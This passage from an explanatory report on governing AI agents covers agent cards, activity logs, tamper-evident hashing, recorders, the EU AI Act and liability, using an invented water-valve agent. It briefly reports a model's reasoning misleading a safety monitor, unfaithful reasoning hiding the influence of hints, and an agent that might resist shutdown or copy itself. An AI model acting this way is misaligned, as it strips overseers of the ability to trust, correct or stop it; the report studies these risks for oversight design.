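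Some of the labels sound broader than what they cover. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "capabilities" are mainly communication features, such as whether the agent can stream its responses. The security requirements apply to contacting the agent and don't limit what the agent can do to anything else. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden.

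The leak agent's manifest might list one skill, reporting whether Mill Street has a leak. Every required field could be correct without mentioning valve 17. That omission is reasonable for a contractor's software that only needs leak reports, but a safety inspector needs to know about the valve.

A manifest can carry a digital signature, which helps the recipient check who published it and whether anyone has altered it, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed manifest can still contain false claims. They checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid manifests. A2A may be more common inside companies, where a public search wouldn't find it. Six of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index support it, and all six are for businesses.

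### A card for the leak-response agent

The card below describes arrangement D, the language-model agent on Mill Street. All the details are invented. The four rows from "Equipment controlled" to "Manual override" cover the physical side.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit water loss from leaks on Mill Street at night. Not for pumps, tanks or water quality. |
| Owner and authority | The head of network operations owns the agent and approved its control of valve 17 on November 30, 2026. |
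| Who may instruct it | The operator on duty. No customers or other agents. |
| Configuration | Leak model 3.1; language model, fixed version 5.2; instruction 7; harness 2.4. |
| Tools and interacting entities | Reads leak scores and the maintenance schedule, closes valve 17, messages the repair crew. |
| Autonomy | Observer level. Closes the valve without approval; the control room gets an alert. |
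| Evidence of least privilege | On November 27, a tester used the agent's account to try to close valve 18, open valve 17 and edit the schedule. All three attempts failed. |
| Tests | In a replay of 100 past alerts, it closed the valve for 90 of 92 real leaks and 3 of 8 false alarms. |
| Known weakness | Cannot detect maintenance work that nobody has filed. |
| Equipment controlled | Valve 17, which supplies 140 homes, two fire hydrants and a dialysis clinic. |
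| Operating limits | Takes at least three minutes to close. One closure a night. No closures from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., when the clinic may be treating patients. The valve's controller enforces these limits. |
| Safe state | If the agent or its connection fails, the valve stays where it is and the operator decides what to do. |
| Manual override | A control-room switch disconnects the agent. A crew can open the valve by hand within 20 minutes. Last drill: November 24. |
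| Valid until | May 31, 2027, or any earlier change to the configuration, tools, valve or clinic hours. |

Each operating limit prevents a specific problem. The limit on how fast a valve closes prevents pressure surges that can damage pipes. The limit of one closure a night stops the agent from shutting the valve again after an operator has opened it. The controller enforces these limits outside the agent, so they still apply if the language model makes a mistake or someone changes its instruction.

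The safe state was harder to choose, because an open valve and a closed one both carry risks. Leaving the valve where it is avoids a sudden change, but if the agent closes it for a false alarm and then fails, the street has no water until someone opens the valve by hand. The card therefore includes how long that takes and the date of the last drill.

The test results suggest that the agent is better than the two-line program, which would have closed the valve for all eight false alarms. But eight is a small sample, and the results are statistically consistent with the agent closing the valve for anywhere from about 9% to 76% of false alarms. The utility should test more false alarms before relying on that advantage.

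Some people would reject this agent after reading its card. One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees insisted that if an agent changes machinery settings, "there has to be a human validation". In their guidance, CISA and its partners also favour having a person in the loop. The utility could reply that a burst main causes more damage while someone wakes an operator. Whoever is right, the head of network operations can't approve the card without seeing that the agent acts alone.

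### Why a card might not help

A card can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. If the clinic starts treating patients overnight, the agent's permitted hours become dangerous, although every version number is still correct. An expiry date helps, but the card could be wrong for almost six months before the next review. The clinic or the utility's customer staff would need a way to report the change to the agent's owner.

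Software changes are easier to catch. The harness could compare the agent's current configuration with the approved baseline each time it starts, and refuse to run if they differ. This check would miss a model that the supplier changed without changing its version number, so the utility should ask for a fixed version. Elsayed and Jones suggest that governance software generate cards from live systems and add new test results continually. That could keep permissions and versions current, but people would still have to decide what the safe state is and who should answer for the agent.

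If the software automatically adds a new valve to the card whenever the agent gains access to one, the card is accurate but nobody has approved the change. The software should flag the difference and wait for the owner's decision.

Publishing a card could also help an attacker. The leak agent's card shows that a closure at night needs no approval and that the agent can mistake unfiled maintenance for a leak. Someone who wanted to cut off the street's water could open a hydrant at three in the morning and wait for the agent to shut the water off. Staufer and colleagues faced a similar problem and included only vulnerabilities that were already public.

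The utility doesn't have to show everyone the same card. A2A already has an extended manifest for authenticated callers, and the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* notes that a manifest with sensitive information may need access control. The utility could tell residents that an AI agent can close the valve, who is responsible and which number to call. Its operators, the clinic, the fire service and safety inspectors could see the limits and override arrangements. Only the utility's engineers and the inspectors could see the detailed weaknesses.

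However, if every developer withheld its safety results for security reasons, the public would again find empty fields in the Agent Index. A developer can usually publish the number of tests, who ran them and how often the agent failed without explaining how to repeat an attack. Keeping a weakness secret also doesn't fix it, and outsiders may still discover it. For example, anyone who has watched the utility's crews at work might guess that some jobs never reach the schedule.

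Perhaps the most serious worry is that a card rewards good paperwork more than safety. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could game an index through superficial, selective disclosure, which is partly why they don't rank developers. A company could write "access is restricted" in the least-privilege field and "regularly tested" in the tests field, and readers would learn almost nothing from the completed card.

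Specific entries make it harder for a company to mislead an inspector. An inspector can check the claim that three unauthorised actions failed on November 27 by trying them again, but can't test "access is restricted" without first asking what it means. A dishonest company could still invent results or test only easy cases, so an outsider should choose some of the tests. For the leak agent, an inspector could add a fake maintenance job to a copy of the schedule, send a high leak score and see whether the agent leaves the valve open. For an agent that only sends meeting reminders, that much checking would cost more than most of its mistakes.

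## What should be recorded while an agent acts?

An agent card describes what an agent may do, but it can't explain what the agent did on a particular night. For that, the utility needs an activity log, the time-ordered record of what the agent received, decided and did. Suppose the leak-response agent closes valve 17 because a contractor is flushing a hydrant, and the residents of Mill Street wake up without water. Whoever investigates will have six questions:

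- What did the agent perceive?
- What did its models put out?
- Which action did it choose?
- Under whose authority did it act?
- What changed in the street?
- Who could have intervened?

Ordinary business records often cover only one or two of these. For instance, Knight Capital's trading records showed which trades its program made but not why it made them.

### The log of one closure

The log below is invented, like the agent's card. Its entries come from the agent's harness, the valve's controller and the control room. The last column lists what an investigator could not establish if the utility had not recorded that field.

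| Field | Entry | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 2, 2026. Score received 03:00:04, command sent 03:00:19, valve shut 03:03:25. | Whether anyone had time to intervene |
| Agent and versions | Leak-response agent; leak model 3.1, language model 5.2, instruction 7, harness 2.4 | Whether the utility had tested this combination |
| Readings | Pressure fell from 4.1 to 3.2 bar in two minutes. Schedule lookup: no work planned. | What the agent perceived |
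| Outputs | Leak model: 0.92. Language model: a tool call to close valve 17. | Whether a model chose the closure |
| Instruction | Investigate any leak score above 0.9 and protect the network | Whether the agent was following orders |
| Permission used | The agent's own valve account, which the head of network operations approved on November 30. No approval needed for each closure. | Under whose authority it acted |
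| Command | Close valve 17 over three minutes | What the harness sent to the valve |
| Measured result | Valve position: shut. Pressure downstream: 0.2 bar. | Whether the street lost its water |
| Alert | On the control-room screen at 03:00:20. Nobody used the disconnect switch. | Who could have intervened |

The log should include the language model's output, the command and the measured result for each valve closure, because the three usually match but can differ when something goes wrong. If the model named valve 17 but the harness sent the command to valve 71, an investigator would need the command to find the mistake. If the harness sent the right command but the valve jammed, only the measured result would show the failure. That result has to come from a sensor on the valve or the pipe, because the valve tool can wrongly report success.

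An engineer needs the recorded pressure readings to check the score of 0.92 by running leak model 3.1 on them again. If the model returns 0.92 again, the software worked as designed, and the engineer can turn to the gauge and the hydrant. The engineer also needs the version number, since leak model 3.2 might return 0.70 on the same readings.

An investigator needs the times to judge whether the operator had a real chance to intervene. The alert appeared at 03:00:20 and the valve was shut at 03:03:25, so the operator had about three minutes to use the switch, which leaves the valve in its current position. If the control room's clock ran four minutes fast, its record would put the alert at 03:04:20, almost a minute after the valve shut, and the investigator would wrongly clear the operator.

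At PocketOS, the permission would have been the most important field, because the deletion command itself was valid.

This log has no record of the contractor because nobody filed the job. An investigator who read the entry "no work planned" would at least know to check with the maintenance office, where the rest of the explanation is.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) proposed the log as one of three measures for visibility, which it defines as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. The paper deals mainly with agents that a company runs for its users, because that company can already see the agents' inputs and outputs.

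An agent identifier is a label on what an agent sends out. It could be a line in the header of a web request or a watermark on an image, although a determined user may be able to remove the watermark. The identifier's designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. It might indicate only that some AI agent is involved, or it might point to one agent and the card that describes it. If a regulator receives reports of an agent running a financial scam, it could use a specific identifier on the payments to find the company that operates the agent, then ask that company to investigate the agent or shut it down.

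Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the company can block an action or pause the agent. It doesn't require a log. For example, a chat service can delete an abusive message immediately without storing a copy. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a list of forbidden tools, because the software has to decide immediately. They also propose monitoring groups of agents, because thousands of agents moving money quickly could crash a market even though one doing so may be harmless.

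Activity logs help answer questions that can't be answered when the agent acts. Suppose a company's agent screens applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Each rejection may look reasonable alone, and a bias may become visible only across thousands of rejections, perhaps years later and at many companies. The logs might therefore have to be kept after the agent is retired. If a newer agent takes over its memory, an investigator would need both agents' logs.

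On Mill Street, an identifier would let the valve's controller distinguish the agent's commands from the operator's. A monitor could stop the valve from closing a second time in one night, and the log would help explain why it closed the first time.

Chan and colleagues wanted more research into whether the measures were feasible and how to limit the damage they could do to privacy. They did not call for immediate rules.

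### What developers have built since

Monitoring has advanced furthest, with Anthropic's live monitors and the automated check in Claude Code. These are far more practical than asking a person about every command, but monitors can fail too. In one case, Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled a monitor that read the model's reasoning.

Progress on identifiers is patchier. Since 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests with a private key that only OpenAI holds, and websites can check the signature with the matching public key. This is much better than a plain header, which any program can copy, but it identifies the product, not the user who gave the order. Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol can sign their manifests, but public manifests are still rare.

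Logs of language-model agents are often very detailed, because the harness already handles every instruction, tool call and result as text. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to monitor software, has published common names for the parts of an agent's run, such as a model call or a tool call. These names let an investigator search different suppliers' logs in the same way.

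These pieces don't yet fit together well. For example, session identifiers would have let Anthropic tell which of its customers' tool calls came from the same session.

### How chained hashes reveal a change

The utility keeps its own log and might want to alter it after an accident. For example, an engineer could change the leak score from 0.92 to 0.97 to make the closure look more reasonable. Chained hashes make such a change detectable.

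A hash is a fixed-length number that software calculates from data so that changing the data almost always changes the number. In a chain, the software calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

A toy version needs only arithmetic. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number in the new entry and keep the last three digits. This chain starts from 7:

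| Entry | Number in the log | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leak score, in per cent | 92 | 7 × 31 + 92 = 309 | 309 |
| 2. Valve closed | 17 | 309 × 31 + 17 = 9,596 | 596 |
| 3. Minutes until it was shut | 3 | 596 × 31 + 3 = 18,479 | 479 |

If the engineer changes 92 to 97, the correct hash for the first entry becomes 314, which doesn't match the stored 309. The engineer could also recalculate all three hashes, giving 314, 751 and 284. The forged log is then consistent, so nobody with only that log can detect the change. But if the utility had already sent the original final hash, 479, to its regulator, the regulator could compare it with 284 and know that somebody had altered the log.

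The toy rule is far too weak for real use. After changing the score to 97, the engineer could change the last entry from 3 to 198 and get 479 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes. Cryptographers designed it to make such substitutes impractical to find.

Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true. If the pressure gauge was stuck, the chain preserves the wrong reading. The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If the harness never recorded a second closure, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry follows the last one recorded. And if the utility sends the regulator a hash once an hour, the engineer has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

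A separate record is the best way to find missing log entries. If the valve's own controller counted two closures that night and the agent's log contains one, the investigator knows to look for the other. The record needs to be separate for the same reason that the float switch on the storage tank needs its own sensor.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Engineers have recorded what machines do for much longer than there have been language-model agents. Their recorders differ mainly in which of the six questions they cover:

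| Recorder | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | At least 25 hours of data on the aircraft's movement, controls and engines, plus sound from the cockpit | What the crew thought but didn't say |
| Event data recorder in a car | Speed, braking and seat belts, for about five seconds before a crash | What any driving software detected |
| Data storage for automated driving, under UN Regulation No. 157 | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | What the sensors detected, and why the system acted |
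| Ethical black box (proposal) | A robot's sensor data and relevant internal states | Depends on which states the designer includes |

Flight recorders come closest to covering everything. US rules require airliners built since 2002 to record at least 88 kinds of data. Independent investigators take charge of the recorders after a serious accident, so the airline doesn't decide what the investigators see. But a recording can be too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in mid-air, and the NTSB never heard what the pilots said because the voice recorder kept only two hours of audio and nobody stopped it before it overwrote the audio from the flight.

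A car's event data recorder would have been little help in investigating Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. It would have shown the car's speed and braking, but not that the driving software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, starting more than five seconds before impact. It might not have saved even that data, because a sharp change in speed usually triggers these recorders, and hitting a person may barely slow a heavy car. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator decided to extend the period recorded before a crash from five seconds to 20.

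UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch the road. The recorder it requires is mainly meant to show whether the person or the system was driving. A similar recorder on Mill Street would log who controlled valve 17 at each moment, which covers authority and intervention but not what the agent perceived.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and internal status, because investigators would need these records to find out why it had caused an accident and who was accountable. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and other colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots, such as those that work with people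 in care homes.

Recording everything a robot sees is difficult because video takes up so much storage. A camera that produces 5 megabits a second fills about 54 gigabytes a day, or nearly 10 terabytes in six months. A robot's owner could keep every command and decision but save video only from the minutes around a collision, a stop or a complaint. As with a car's recorder, the risk is that somebody has to guess in advance which events will matter.

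### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI safety components in the supply of water. Once those duties apply, the Mill Street agent could fall under them. The relevant parts are in three articles:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitor it after sale and in use.
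- Article 19 makes the provider keep the logs that are under its control. The period has to suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for the logs under its own control. The deployer must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act lists none for a water agent, so a log that omits the measured result or the permission used might still comply.

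Six months is long enough to investigate a valve closure that residents noticed the next morning. It could be far too short for the hiring agent, whose bias might take years to appear, and it would have been too short for the history of Knight Capital's code. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. A deployer would be wise to keep its own configuration records at least as long, since they take up little space.

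### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion

Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, lists five typical parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a source label, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. The valve log has all of these except the severity level, which would let the utility's staff find valve closures among thousands of routine schedule lookups.

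The draft also describes what should trigger an entry. Some triggers come from normal operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. Others come from automated monitoring, such as when the model's performance drifts or inputs fall outside its domain. People who oversee the system can also trigger entries. The definitions cover the transfer of control from one controller to another, which would be useful for recording when an operator takes over from the agent.

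The draft's requirements are fairly loose. It says that log entries "should be timestamped", which in standards is a recommendation, because requirements use "shall". Organisations must make it possible to trace connections between events where that is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. They choose which events to log based on their own risk assessment. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

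This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover both spam filters and robots. But a company with a poor risk assessment will log the wrong events, and the utility might never have considered unfiled maintenance in its assessment. The most practical requirement may be that the organisation document what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. A valve agent that can no longer write to its log should probably stop closing valves and alert the operator.

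National standards bodies voted on this draft between November 18, 2025, and February 10, 2026. Smith (2026) reported in the newsletter article *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed it as under development.

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this work to the AI Act. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the draft's requirements for using risk management to choose which events to log, for monitoring by providers and deployers, and for biometric identification. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists May 28, 2026, as the start of the public enquiry and May 30, 2027, as the planned publication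 date. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

### The reasons a model gives

Many agents' logs include the reasoning the language model generates before the agent acts. For the closure on Mill Street, this might read, "The score is high and no work is planned, so a burst main is likely." That sentence may not be what caused the closure, though an investigator will be tempted to treat it as the cause.

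A model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Today's models are much more capable, but their reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful. An explanation that the model writes afterwards, like the one Crane called a confession, is even weaker evidence.

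The utility would learn more from an experiment. If the log contains everything the language model received, an engineer can replay the decision 100 times against a simulated valve, then change one input and replay it another 100 times. Suppose the agent closes the valve in 96 runs when the schedule is empty and in five when the schedule lists the hydrant work. The missing job then accounts for nearly all the closures, whatever the model wrote. If the agent closes the valve in 96 runs either way, the schedule had little effect, and filing the job wouldn't have kept the street's water on.

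This works only while the same model is available. If the supplier has retired language model 5.2, the engineer can test only a different one. A utility that wants to be able to investigate an accident a year later should therefore ask its supplier how long each version will stay available for testing.

The agent's reasoning is still worth recording because it can point to a misunderstanding that an engineer would never have thought to test for, such as the agent taking "main" to mean the main valve. The log should keep the reasoning separate from the readings, commands and results so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

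### Logs that don't join up

Four organisations may hold records of one valve closure. The language model's developer may have the model's input and output text, and the agent's supplier may have the harness's tool calls. The utility has the valve's position and the alert, and the contractor has a worksheet that lists the hydrant. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log can show more about the tool's own effects.

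An investigator has to match the records kept by different companies. A request in the developer's log at 03:00:12 and a command in the utility's log at 03:00:19 probably belong together, but the times aren't enough to match them if the supplier runs 200 similar agents and dozens of them sent requests in the same few seconds. A random identifier that travels with the request through every system would show which entries belong together. Web services already pass such identifiers to each other to trace faults. For an agent, every company involved would have to store the identifier with its own entry and pass it on, because the identifier can't link records past a company that drops it.

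Some of the records may not exist. In 2024 Chan and colleagues noted that cloud providers were offering businesses language models with no logging of inputs or outputs. One provider's version kept logs for 72 hours. If the utility chose that service and asked for the text after four days, the logs would be gone. The AI Act doesn't fully close this gap, because providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. The utility could close it by having its own harness save everything it sends to the model and gets back.

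There is another gap in the record when one agent starts another. If the leak agent hands the schedule lookup to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's log needs the identifier of the agent that started it. Otherwise, the investigator finds a wrong answer with no record of which agent requested it.

### Agents that nobody else runs

When someone downloads a model with public weights and runs an agent at home, there is no company between them and the agent to attach an identifier or keep a log. Chan and colleagues call this decentralised deployment, and look for other companies that might be able to observe the agent.

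Cloud providers are one group that could ask for proof that agents carry identifiers, because a person who wants to run thousands of agents will probably rent computers. This check would miss a single agent running on a laptop, but a single agent usually does less damage.

Tool providers are the other candidates. A bank could refuse payments from an agent without a trusted identifier, wherever the agent runs. This puts the check close to the harm, where a rule on payments is most effective. But the agent can use the bank's ordinary website and pose as a human customer. Chan and colleagues suggest tests that distinguish people from software, or proof of human identity for risky actions. Agents have since become much better at operating websites, so a test that depends on clicking the right pictures is unlikely to work for long. Proof of identity is stronger, but it requires people to identify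 themselves for things they can now do anonymously.

Both routes would give a few companies a lot of power. A handful of firms rent out most of the world's cloud computing, so if they inspected what their customers run, they would watch much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, users would have to choose one of those companies even if it logged far too much or its agents worked badly in the user's language.

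Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this problem. Tool providers could demand identifiers only for dangerous activities, such as ordering pathogens, and not for everyday ones, such as booking a holiday. Courts could consider a user's identifiers and logs when deciding liability, so that nobody has to be shut out for lacking them. Identifiers could also be free and open-source, following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites and did much to make encrypted connections normal. Someone with such an identifier could run an agent at home and still use a bank's tools. Criminals could get one too, but it would give investigators something to trace.

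### What a full log exposes

The valve agent's log contains little about anybody except the operator, but the log of the utility's customer service agent would include names, addresses, unpaid bills and perhaps a message from a customer who needs water for dialysis. An agent that reads a person's email and books their travel produces a log that records much of that person's daily life. Chan and colleagues write that if agents stand in for people in many activities, information about the agents might be "tantamount to information about the users".

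They propose giving each reader only as much detail as that reader needs. Residents might get the number of closures each month, and a researcher might get individual entries with the names removed. An investigator might get full entries about one incident after explaining why they are necessary, and might also need a third party's approval if the case concerns a particular user. US commodity markets provide a precedent, since the regulator collects identifying details only about traders whose positions exceed a threshold.

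Removing names from a log doesn't always hide who it describes. If the log records a burst pipe at the only house on Mill Street with a swimming pool, the neighbours will know whose it is. Access rules don't protect people if a thief copies the whole log, so the utility should leave out what it will never need. For example, the leak agent can record that the operator on duty received an alert and leave the operator's name in the staff rota.

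Chained hashes make deletion harder. A customer may have a legal right to get their details removed, but if the software deletes a name from an old entry, that entry no longer matches its hash. The utility can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only their hash in the log. When it deletes the file, the chain remains intact.

A plain hash isn't enough here, because a town has so few phone numbers that someone could hash them all and look for a match. The software should add a long random number to each customer's details before it calculates the hash, and delete that number together with the details. Once both are deleted, the log still proves that the agent sent a message at 03:00 on a particular night, but nobody can use the hash to find out who received it.

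## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

A complete log can establish what an agent did, but it doesn't settle who must pay for the damage. Take the storage tank that overflows because the utility's agent starts the pump and its loop ends before it makes the call to stop. The water runs into a neighbour's cellar and ruins a boiler, a floor and some furniture. Five parties each controlled something that could have prevented this:

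- The model developer trained the language model, whose reply reached its length limit before the second tool call.
- The agent builder wrote the harness, which did nothing when the loop ended with the pump running.
- The tool supplier sold the pump's control software, which has no maximum running time.
- The utility, as deployer, let the agent run the pump without a float switch.
- The operator on duty, as the user, had an alert on the screen and didn't look at it.

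Each of them can point to the other four. The agent itself can't pay, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

### Why penalties don't work on software

Lawyers and economists have long studied agents in the older sense of people, such as brokers, employees and company directors, who act for someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of this relationship and the common law of agency to AI agents. It uses agency law to identify what can go wrong, without arguing that this law already governs software.

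His example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user can't easily tell beforehand whether the agent is good at retail, or afterwards whether it made the money honestly. The instruction also doesn't specify which customers the agent may target or how. By law, a human agent must interpret such gaps reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification.

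Loyalty is another problem because the company that built the agent may expect it to serve the company's commercial interests as well as the user's interests. Delegation is also a problem. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but a software agent may be able to start copies of itself whenever that seems useful.

Principals usually deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argues that all three transfer badly:

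- A commission motivates a salesperson who wants money, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily want any. A developer could train an agent to value its own funds, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.
- Monitoring every step cancels much of the benefit of delegating, and agents can work too fast for people to follow. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.
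- A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, who may also lose a licence or a reputation. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose. If a developer trained it to value its freedom, it might resist being switched off.

Incentives also address the wrong fault in many cases. They help when an agent is capable but unwilling, whereas the pump agent's reply was cut short, which a bonus would not have prevented.

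This is a strong argument against punishing software, but a weak one against penalties in general. A fine can work by persuading the utility to buy a float switch, even if it doesn't deter the pump agent. Kolt also favours liability for the people and companies involved, to compensate victims and to make those companies more careful.

Applying the rules for human agents to AI agents unchanged could discourage supervision. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

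In the flood, the utility could have prevented the harm by fitting a switch, and the agent builder could have done so by adding a few lines of code. The party most able to pay may be the model developer, which is probably the richest of the five but doesn't know that the tank exists. When the two criteria conflict, the ability to prevent harm seems the better guide, because if the richest party always pays, the others have less reason to be careful.

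Liability for negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The difficulty is smaller for the tank, because any water engineer can foresee what happens if a pump stays on, even if nobody foresaw that a reply would be cut off at that moment.

### The EU has no separate category for agents

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has an interface. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

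In the flood, the model developer therefore has duties for the language model, the agent builder has duties as provider of the system, and the utility has duties as deployer. This avoids the dispute over which programs count as agents. Together, the two-line valve program and its leak model are probably an AI system too, although a simple timer isn't.

Whether the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply depends on what the agent is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meetings may only have to meet transparency rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, also includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water.

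It is hard to say whether the pump agent is a safety component under the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency doesn't qualify.

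The agent builder could say that the agent merely automates the filling of a tank. The householder could reply that its failure flooded a cellar, which meets the second half of the definition. But another new provision, which brings AI back in when its failure would be dangerous, mentions health and safety but not property. The original Act's introduction also raises doubt because it describes safety components in infrastructure as ones the system doesn't need in order to function. The case for treating the leak agent as high-risk is stronger, because closing the wrong valve can cut off water to a dialysis clinic and two hydrants.

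The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such cases. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, infrastructure AI must meet several conditions together to be classified as high-risk. The first is that the provider intends it as a safety component. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that human involvement doesn't prevent a high-risk classification. Adding an approval button to the leak agent would therefore not change its classification. The draft dates from May 2026, before the definition changed.

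### When the rules start to apply

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates for the Act. The table also includes the two product laws that matter most for agents.

| Date | What starts to apply |
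|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | AI Act transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| December 9, 2026 | National laws under the revised Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market or into service after that date |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including water supply |
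| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

A high-risk system that is already on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If the agent builder sells its pump agent to one utility in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged design to others in 2028 under the exemption. If the utility is a public authority, the exemption ends in August 2030.

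The exemption may last a long time for a bridge inspection camera, but an agent's builder may replace its language model several times a year. It isn't clear how large a replacement counts as a significant change, which would end the exemption. A builder that wants to keep the exemption would have a reason to stay with an old model, even if a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex for products that remain mainly under their own laws. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational safety in Europe, explains that this takes machinery out of the Act's technical obligations. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Until then, a robot maker has to meet the Machinery Regulation's shorter provisions on machines whose behaviour evolves.

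### Where agents strain the AI Act

Much of the Act assumes that a provider can assess a product before selling it, and that the product then stays roughly the same. Nannini and colleagues, who wrote before the July amendment, examine several ways agents break this assumption.

An agent with k tools can make n tool calls in up to kⁿ different sequences. The Mill Street agent has three tools, so three calls allow 27 sequences, which an engineer could test in a morning. An agent with 40 tools making ten calls has about 10 quadrillion possible sequences, and more cases to test if the inputs vary.

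Another problem is drift. A provider can anticipate and assess how an agent picks tools from a documented list, but an agent that builds up a memory over months and begins to use its tools in new ways may no longer be the system that the provider assessed. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but when an agent changes gradually, there is no obvious moment at which the modification happens.

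Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift is untraceable. That follows fairly directly from the Act's requirements on accuracy, logging and oversight, but their description of it as current law is out of date, because the requirements will apply to most high-risk uses only from December 2027. A provider can also avoid some of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each task.

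The gap around tool suppliers is harder to close. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But when an agent finds a new tool while it is running, the provider has no written agreement with the tool's supplier. Nannini and colleagues find that such suppliers fall almost entirely outside the Act. A provider could limit its agent to tools from companies that have signed an agreement, but some customers buy agents because the agents can find new tools themselves.

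An agent that hands work to three specialised agents could be one AI system or four, depending on whether companies sell the specialised agents separately. The number of systems determines how many assessments somebody has to make.

Fink, a legal scholar cited by Nannini and colleagues, warns that the person overseeing a system may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She wasn't blameless, but Uber had designed a system that depended on her attention.

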